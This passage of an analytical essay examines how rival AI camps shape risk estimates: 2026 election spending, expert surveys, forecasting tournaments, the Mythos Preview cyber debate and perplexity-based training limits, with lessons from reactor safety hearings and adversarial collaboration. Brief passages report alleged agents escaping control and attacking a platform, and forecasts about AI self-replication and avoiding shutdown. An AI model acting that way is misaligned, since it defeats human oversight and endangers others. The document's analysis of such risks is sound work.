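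Much of the AI money went to one Democratic primary in New York. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature. He lost, but told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

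In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it chose. Public First, though funded mainly by an AI company, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The candidates Gage names suggest a simpler explanation for the results.

| Network | Party of candidate | Won | Lost |
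|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Democrat | 1 | 0 |
| Leading the Future | Republican | 0 | 3 |
| Public First | Democrat | 4 | 0 |
| Public First | Republican | 1 | 4 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party alone predicts 12 of the 13 results. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed Republican Scott Singer, who lost. The table leaves out Leading the Future's other wins, which were in safe seats. Public First also had at least one win in a safe seat, that of Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, in San Francisco, where a Republican had almost no chance.

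Two smaller committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they linked to the AI industry and reported that all 11 of their targets lost. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total counts him twice. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, which Gage warns makes the effect of the committees' spending hard to separate from the national swing. A researcher could separate the two by comparing the targets with similar Republicans whom no AI committee opposed.

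The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because the advertisements were often about other subjects. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

### More than two camps

Commentators disagree on how many camps there are. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counts three, while Gage counts six. McQue's guide for American public radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes the dispute as "not a clash between two opposing sides".

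| Faction | Main aim or concern | Part in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Fast development under one federal law | Funded Leading the Future |
| AI Safety | Binding rules to prevent catastrophe | Funded Public First |
| AI Populists | Who controls AI | Opposed candidates they linked to the industry |
| MAGA Populists | The power of large technology companies | Voted against data centers |
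| AI Ethics | Discrimination and other present harms | No election spending |
| Pragmatists | Workable laws | Helped draft bills, stayed out of campaigns |

One analyst chose these categories rather than deriving them from a survey, and another could reasonably merge or split some of them. Bristow and colleagues list nine questions that divide people who work on AI, such as whether openly released models are a serious danger and whether AI companies hold too much power. Answering each question yes or no gives 512 possible sets of answers.

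AI companies and their staff are also divided, so the industry has no single position on what Congress should do. OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees gave to Dream NYC, a committee allied with Public First. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

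Local opposition to data centers cuts across the camps even more. On election day, voters in ten states sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. A resident who worries about noise or electricity bills may have no opinion on human extinction or biased software. Safety groups that want to slow AI might welcome the votes, but keeping a data center out of one town does not stop a company from building it elsewhere.

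### When developers give the warnings

In the other disputes, the companies selling the technology usually said it was safe. General Electric gave implausibly low odds of a failed reactor shutdown, and the Global Climate Coalition deleted its own advisers' rebuttal of contrarian theories. Some of the strongest warnings about AI, however, come from its developers. Kaste notes in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the chief executives of two of the most important AI companies signed the extinction statement.

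The closest precedent is the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which also began with people who could have done the dangerous work themselves. But Berg and his colleagues were academics with no product to sell, and they stopped the experiments they had warned about. The executives who signed the extinction statement kept building more powerful systems. Some argue that less careful rivals would take the lead if they stopped, which may be true, but every developer can make that argument.

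A seller's warning usually deserves extra weight because it may cost sales, but this one is harder to interpret. It may also impress investors or lead to rules that hurt competitors more. The companies' later actions are better evidence of their intentions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the year after its chief executive signed the statement. Anthropic has paid for a campaign for binding rules on companies like itself, which is more consistent with its warnings, though Citation Needed reports that critics think those rules would help its business. Critics in the ethics and pro-development camps agree on little else, but both dismiss the developers' warnings as self-serving.

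## What the AI camps do to estimates of AI risk

Critics' suspicions about AI developers' motives would matter less if outsiders could check the developers' warnings. Outsiders could check claims about reactor risk once there was a long record of operation and accidents. No comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe, so anyone who estimates its probability has to rely heavily on judgement, and people in different camps tend to judge differently.

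### Why AI estimates are so exposed

AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. Engineers in 1985 could still learn something useful about a pump from its 1975 failure rate. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how quickly MMLU, a multiple-choice test that companies used to compare language models, became obsolete. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. By 2025 scores had passed 90%, close to the practical ceiling of about 93% (roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors), and companies then stopped reporting them. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's broad index of tests rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

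A sound study can therefore be out of date by the time people cite it. In January 2024 the think tank RAND reported that teams planning an imaginary biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using its model Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Both results may be right, because they concern different models, but each side can keep citing the one that supports its view.

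Developers also hold much of the data. In autumn 2026 METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. dprkay (2026) pointed out in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR could share almost none of the relevant data. Readers had to decide how far to trust Anthropic and the group it had given access. As with Nora and Paul, two careful people could read the same report and reach different estimates.

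### What AI researchers disagree about

Even researchers who belong to no camp give widely different estimates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

Wording affected dates even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The two answers are 69 years apart, so people can cite whichever one suits their argument.

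Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that they fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The survey cannot show whether knowing these ideas makes experts worry or whether worry leads them to read about the danger, though safety researchers could take the result as a sign that sceptics have not done the reading.

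In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) searched 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, for the beliefs that separate AI optimists from pessimists. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and values. The researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same subject and used the models to look for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after all the pair's other disagreements were settled.

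The first figure in each cell below is a premise type's share of root disagreements. The figure in brackets is its share of all premises, which is the result to expect if people disputed every type equally often. The values figure for relationships covers all disagreements, not only root ones.

| Subject | Causes and effects | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) | 11% (17%) |
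| Jobs | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (16%) |
| Human relationships | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) | 33% (26%) |

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects its abilities to grow gradually, with many good AI systems to counter a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

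The figures for facts are low partly because of the method, since speakers mention many facts that nobody disputes, such as Yampolskiy's point that perpetual motion is impossible. The models also had to guess at premises that guests left unstated. About 76% of conclusions depended on at least one such premise, and values were the type that guests most often left unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the models at least seem to have summarised the guests accurately.

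Podcast guests mostly discuss what the host asks about, so a guest who is never asked who profits from AI may not mention it. The study also compares optimists with pessimists, so it does not contradict Bristow and colleagues' finding that safety researchers and ethics researchers differ in their values. It does suggest that much of the argument about extinction is over predictions, some of which can be checked over time. Koçak and colleagues worry that such disputes could become conflicts of identity before then.

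### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree mainly about predictions, long discussion might bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 in the "concerned" group were experts on AI or related risks, and the 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated online and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

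At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, these medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the discussion was not the reason their estimates had changed.

One of the best questions found for narrowing the gap between the camps' estimates of AI risk was whether, before 2030, a group such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

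An invented example shows why the answer to even a dramatic question may narrow the gap so little. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20%, thinks a "yes" has a 50% chance, and would move to 25% after a "yes" or 15% after a "no". A sceptic puts the risk at 0.10%, thinks a "yes" has a 10% chance, and would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 24 points, because the concerned forecaster would move much further than the sceptic, while a "no" would narrow it to about 15. If the true chance of a "yes" is 30%, the average gap afterwards would be about 18 points, only about a tenth smaller than the original.

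The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic put it at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and in what form the harm might come. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. It is better evidence that these participants' disagreement did not come from a lack of exposure to the other side.

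Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, but some for earlier dates can. Many of the sceptics had taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a review in September 2025 found both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and the experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

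The concerned group was more accurate about how fast AI improves. This does not show that its 20% estimate is right, because the sceptics could be wrong about speed and still be right that people will keep control of AI. The review also found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term catastrophe.

Recent events also bear on the question about escape. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the state also claims hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days in July. OpenAI itself has published a report on a July breach of its research infrastructure. This is closer to a "yes" than anything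 the participants had seen in 2023, though none of it is an evaluator's finding that a system can survive on its own.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested the ethics community's complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

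With samples this large, a substantial distraction effect would probably have shown up. But survey respondents can add a second worry without giving up the first, whereas funders and legislators often have to choose between the two.

The critics have a fairly good example in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks rather than bias or freedom of speech. An agency with a limited budget had openly set aside bias, one of the ethics community's main concerns. But the government's stated reasons were national security and crime, so talk of extinction may not have been the cause.

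American lawmaking in 2024 suggests that warnings about extinction did not distract legislators from AI's present harms. In May, a year after the extinction statement, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. In September, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI catastrophes. The experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim for public opinion, but nobody has shown what budgets funders would have set or what laws legislators would have passed without the warnings.

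### How big a leap was Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, called Anthropic's report on the model "(possibly) terrifying" in the title of his response, but he also quoted an observer who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model (Marcus, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

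*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British institute AISI, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Quinn, a technology journalist, led with that uncertainty and concluded that it was too early to judge. The two accounts agree on the results but put different ones first.

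Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated two skills separately. One is exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

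Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal. They had read their evidence correctly, but it came from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or from tests so easy that they could no longer separate the models because both scored near the maximum.

The second skill is finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious software flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and about 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were searching much harder. If they had spent four times as much on the search in May as in 2025, they would have found slightly fewer flaws per dollar.

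The strongest evidence against a leap in AI's ability to find software flaws came from curl, heavily checked software for transferring data. The AI model Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Mozilla, however, judged it to be as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in judging which flaws were real and serious.

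Almost everyone in the dispute had something to gain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a public share offering that week and that OpenAI had written to its own investors after the announcement. AISLE, a start-up that claimed some small open models could recognise several of the same flaws, sells a competing way to find them. Epoch AI had previously built a mathematics test with OpenAI's money without telling all the contributors about the funding, though its finding here favoured OpenAI's rival.

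Some people also took positions that did not suit their camp. Rob Wiblin, who works for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, had made an alarming video about Mythos. When critics called it exaggerated, he put the odds that they were right at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Mowshowitz usually sides with those who fear AI, but in *Claude Mythos #3* he did not think the model broke the trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed. He still found its hacking ability "quite scary".

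Anthropic's announcement therefore suited its interests. The evidence supports its claim of a leap in exploit development, but the leap it claimed in finding flaws remains unproven.

### A speed limit for AI

The second dispute was between two companies that both say they want limits. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to agree on those limits. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

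GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and The Rupture Brief reports that the company's models began solving open mathematics problems once their loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expected further big changes between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

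On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal but said that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Developers can change it through how they train the model and format the test. And a cap on the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He supported the first point with OpenAI's models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

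| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to dislike the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same file. One divides the file into 120 tokens, so its loss is 0.83 per token, and the other divides it into 150, so its loss is 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Kaplan and Pachocki also measured loss on different private code, so nobody can compare their figures directly.

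The objection about reinforcement learning does not depend on Anthropic's interests, though. Mowshowitz (2026) had raised it four days earlier in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, while praising OpenAI for publishing and calling on Anthropic to do the same. Ivanov tested it in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, they improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, since developers under a cap would put more effort into other methods. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could use the time to invent better ways to train.

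OpenAI's position was not purely self-interested either. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, and a limit near 0.70 would soon have restricted OpenAI. But neither he nor OpenAI's leaders, who wrote a companion essay, proposed outside verification, so each company would measure itself on code that nobody else could see. Kaplan did suggest independent testers and evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic asked for more scrutiny than OpenAI here, although its own index is also private.

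### The shorter forecasts of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters changed their minds that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at almost every task before 2028. Although the group belongs to the AI safety community, it has not revised its forecasts only in the alarming direction. In December 2025, its new model put fully automated coding about three years later than before.

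In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI still lacked the important human ability to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. Patel had publicly defended a slower forecast, so he risked some of his reputation by dropping it.

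Others saw the same progress but expected a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast later that month, Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI meant to do people's jobs. Such a company might attract more investment by promising automation soon, so his forecast doesn't obviously help it raise money.

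The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may instead have made the same one-time improvement as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had added to the earlier gain, the leading edge should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it is not.

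gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains OpenAI's falling loss in a similar way. The company had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research all at once. These accounts make different predictions. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep getting faster through 2027. If the companies were catching up, it should settle at a steady rate.

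### Errors and suspected motives

People in every camp accuse others of distorting the numbers, and some of the errors are well documented. Shivalika Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies had privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best scores. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. An inflated score helps a company sell its product and also makes AI look more dangerous to people who fear rapid progress.

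Researchers worried about catastrophe have made mistakes too. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues had volunteers use a language model, with its safeguards removed, to look for ways to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They warned that releasing such models would spread dangerous knowledge. But unlike the RAND study, theirs had no comparison group with only a search engine, so they could not tell how much the model had added.

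Estimates of present harms can also be wrong. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a book critical of the industry, overstated a planned data centre's water use relative to a nearby town's by a factor of about a thousand because of a unit error. Andy Masley, who worked in the effective altruism movement, found the error, and Hao corrected it. As often happens with asymmetric scrutiny, someone from another camp had more reason to check the figure.

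The selective scores on Chatbot Arena are a documented distortion, but by companies competing for customers rather than by camps arguing over policy. Nobody has produced a draft or a message showing that the conflict caused the other two errors. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, made a more direct accusation. According to Wired, he told colleagues that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company instead of doing rigorous research. OpenAI rejected that description, and no altered estimate has come to light. Cunningham moved to METR, where he helped write the analysis of OpenAI's perplexity figures.

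## When opposition improves an assessment, and procedures that make use of it

People check a claim most carefully when they hope it is wrong. This habit distorts risk estimates when each camp checks only the other's work, but it also catches errors that colleagues overlook. The US hearings on emergency reactor cooling that began in January 1972 show how much hostile scrutiny can achieve.

### The emergency cooling hearings

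If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system should pump in more before the core melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested such a system on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail, but nobody had predicted the result.

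The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963-75*, a chapter of an official history, describes how the AEC tried to keep news of the tests from getting out, even to its supporters in Congress, and hurriedly issued interim safety rules in June 1971. The news got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the interim rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC then agreed to a public hearing.

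*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants in the hearing as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor makers, a group of 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. AEC employees sat on the board that ran the hearing, but the critics had unusual powers. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that the critics questioned other participants' witnesses on more than 50 of the first 122 days, and that the staff released internal memos and early drafts.

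The AEC's experts disagreed with each other. Two members of the regulatory staff largely rejected its original position, and their views went into the record. The staff also called 12 witnesses from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Aerojet Nuclear Company, some of whom at first disputed parts of its case. Wellock adds that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it.

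The staff proposed stricter rules in April 1973, and the AEC announced its final rule that December.

| Subject | Interim rule, 1971 | Staff proposal, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature of the fuel's metal tubes | 2300°F (1260°C) | 2200°F (1204°C) |
| Share of the tube wall that may oxidise | No limit | 17% |
| Swelling and bursting of tubes | No explicit requirement | Calculations must include them |
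| Water flow in the hottest part of a pressurised water reactor | 0.8 of the average | A separate, more realistic calculation |

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the first two limits mainly to experiments at Oak Ridge. Hot steam makes the tubes brittle, and a rush of cold water can then shatter them, leaving fragments that obstruct the flow. Hobson, an Oak Ridge researcher, heated pieces of tube in steam, dropped them in water and crushed rings cut from them. Rings heated to 2400°F were far more brittle than rings heated to 2200°F, even when similar amounts of unoxidised metal remained, because more oxygen had dissolved in that metal. The rule therefore needed both a temperature limit and an oxidation limit.

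It is harder to say how much of this the critics caused. They did not run the experiments, and the regulatory staff said an oxidation limit had already been foreseen in the interim policy. But the AEC had wanted to settle the matter privately, and it would probably not have held such a hearing without the critics. Their main achievement was bringing out doubts that people inside the AEC and its laboratories already had.

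The hearing could not reveal problems that nobody yet understood. The commissioners noted a "remarkable uniformity of opinion" about the 17% limit, but later tests found that tubes could be brittle below it if they had absorbed more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen. Hache and Chung think the participants in 1973 did not fully realise how much hydrogen mattered. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a claim has survived the objections they knew of, but not that they knew of every important objection.

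*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that the commissioners kept a general requirement that water must still be able to cool the core, partly to guard against unknown failures that the numerical limits did not cover.

Neither camp got everything it wanted. Critics had asked the AEC to close 20 plants or run them at lower power, arguing that the interim rules were inadequate. The AEC refused, and a federal court upheld its refusal in May 1975 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975). Many reactor engineers thought the new rule too cautious, according to a safety review quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975), but the same review stated that no computer program could adequately describe how water would flow in an accident.

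### Why criticism may never end

David Collingridge and Colin Reeve argued in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986) that this kind of conflict usually prevents agreement. Scientists working on a question of no practical importance can accept a result provisionally, because a mistake does little harm. If the result could close a factory, the factory's owners have good reason to challenge every assumption, and their opponents will challenge the owners' evidence in the same way. Collingridge, in *The Limits of Science for Policy*, gives the example of workers who cite scraps of evidence that a chemical is poisonous while managers deny it. Collingridge and Reeve called this the "over-critical" model. In their "under-critical" model, everyone with influence already agrees on a policy, so weak evidence for it gets little scrutiny.

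The cooling dispute fits parts of both models. Before 1971, the AEC and the industry wanted to license large reactors quickly and relied on emergency systems they had hardly tested. Once the critics arrived, the argument took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The hearing still produced a better rule, for reasons that do not apply to every dispute. A laboratory could crush a fuel tube and see whether it broke. The critics could read internal documents and had scientists who understood them, and the AEC had the authority to close the hearing and decide. Collingridge and Reeve's pessimism is more convincing where no affordable experiment can answer the question, or where the losing side can always reopen it somewhere else. They recommended policies that are cheap to reverse, so that less depends on getting the science right first. That advice works well for a pesticide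 permit but helps little when the harm cannot be undone.

### The science court

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed settling such arguments in a science court, where experts for each side would present their evidence and question each other before a panel of impartial scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would rule on disputed facts and leave policy decisions to elected officials.

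The best-known attempt to hold a science court failed. Two utilities wanted to build a 172-mile power line across western Minnesota, and farmers objected. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's effects on health and safety, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to help pay for the court. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), the farmers wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go and whether the utilities should be able to take land without consent, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met.

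Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the protesting farmers and concluded that health was not their main concern. The farmers had emphasised it partly because environmental impact statements gave them a chance to raise it. A ruling on health would therefore have left the main dispute unresolved. Kantrowitz replied that a wider forum could debate values as long as the science court dealt only with facts.

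The Department of Energy had more success in spring 1977, when it used a similar procedure to compare 11 designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored its physics, its engineering and how desirable the finished reactor would be. Some critics changed their minds when they saw convincing evidence, though others did not take the job seriously. Kantrowitz attributed the different outcomes to the department's power to impose the procedure, which the governor lacked. The fusion scientists also shared an employer or funder and broadly wanted the same thing, so their case is weak evidence that a science court could settle a fight between camps.

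### Research that opponents design together

Opponents can also agree on a study before anyone knows the result. They first divide their dispute into questions that data could answer, then choose the methods and researchers together and share the cost. The monarch butterfly studies worked this way.

The Health Effects Institute has made this a permanent arrangement for air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have shared its core costs since 1980. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The institute gave an independent team access, and in 2000 the team put the difference at 28%, which gave everyone better reason to trust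 the original estimate.

Adversarial collaboration makes the agreement stricter. The opponents write down what each theory predicts and what result would count against it, often with a neutral scientist as referee, and then publish together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method after tiring of exchanges in which each side just answered the other's last article. In 2010 he found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Their joint analysis, published in 2023 with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, found that happiness levelled off for an unhappy minority and kept rising for most other people.

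A larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness using brain recordings of 256 people. The results, published in Nature in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up. The procedure did not stop the boundary work either, since more than 100 researchers had signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience before the final publication. It did leave a public record of which predictions had failed, which later researchers can use even if the original opponents won't.

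### Fixed words for uncertainty

The IPCC addresses a simpler source of conflict, that two people can read "likely" and think of different probabilities. It first judges how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, then uses both to state its confidence on a scale from very low to very high. If it can also estimate a probability, it uses a phrase that stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

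| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers often ignore the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. A later study in 24 countries also found that people read the phrases as closer to 50% than their definitions. Readers understood the phrases better when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself, which is an easy change to make. But clearer wording doesn't make the underlying estimate more accurate. There can be up to a one in three chance that the true value lies outside a "likely" range, and for sea level, the values outside the range may matter most.

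### Review by citizens

The Cambridge board showed that residents could follow a technical argument about recombinant DNA. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology developed a regular procedure for involving citizens in such arguments, the consensus conference. About 15 citizens spend two weekends studying a subject and writing their own questions. They then question experts in public for several days and write a report for parliament and the press. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament excluded work on genetically modified animals from a national research programme.

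The result of a public debate can depend on who takes part. In 2003 the British government held a national debate on genetically modified crops, and most of the roughly 37,000 people who returned forms opposed the crops. The organisers also recruited 77 people to reflect the wider population, and this group was less firmly opposed. Citizens are well placed to judge which risks are worth taking and whether experts have answered a question, but they have no special ability to estimate a failure rate, and Danish panels were not designed for that purpose.

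### Weighting experts by their record

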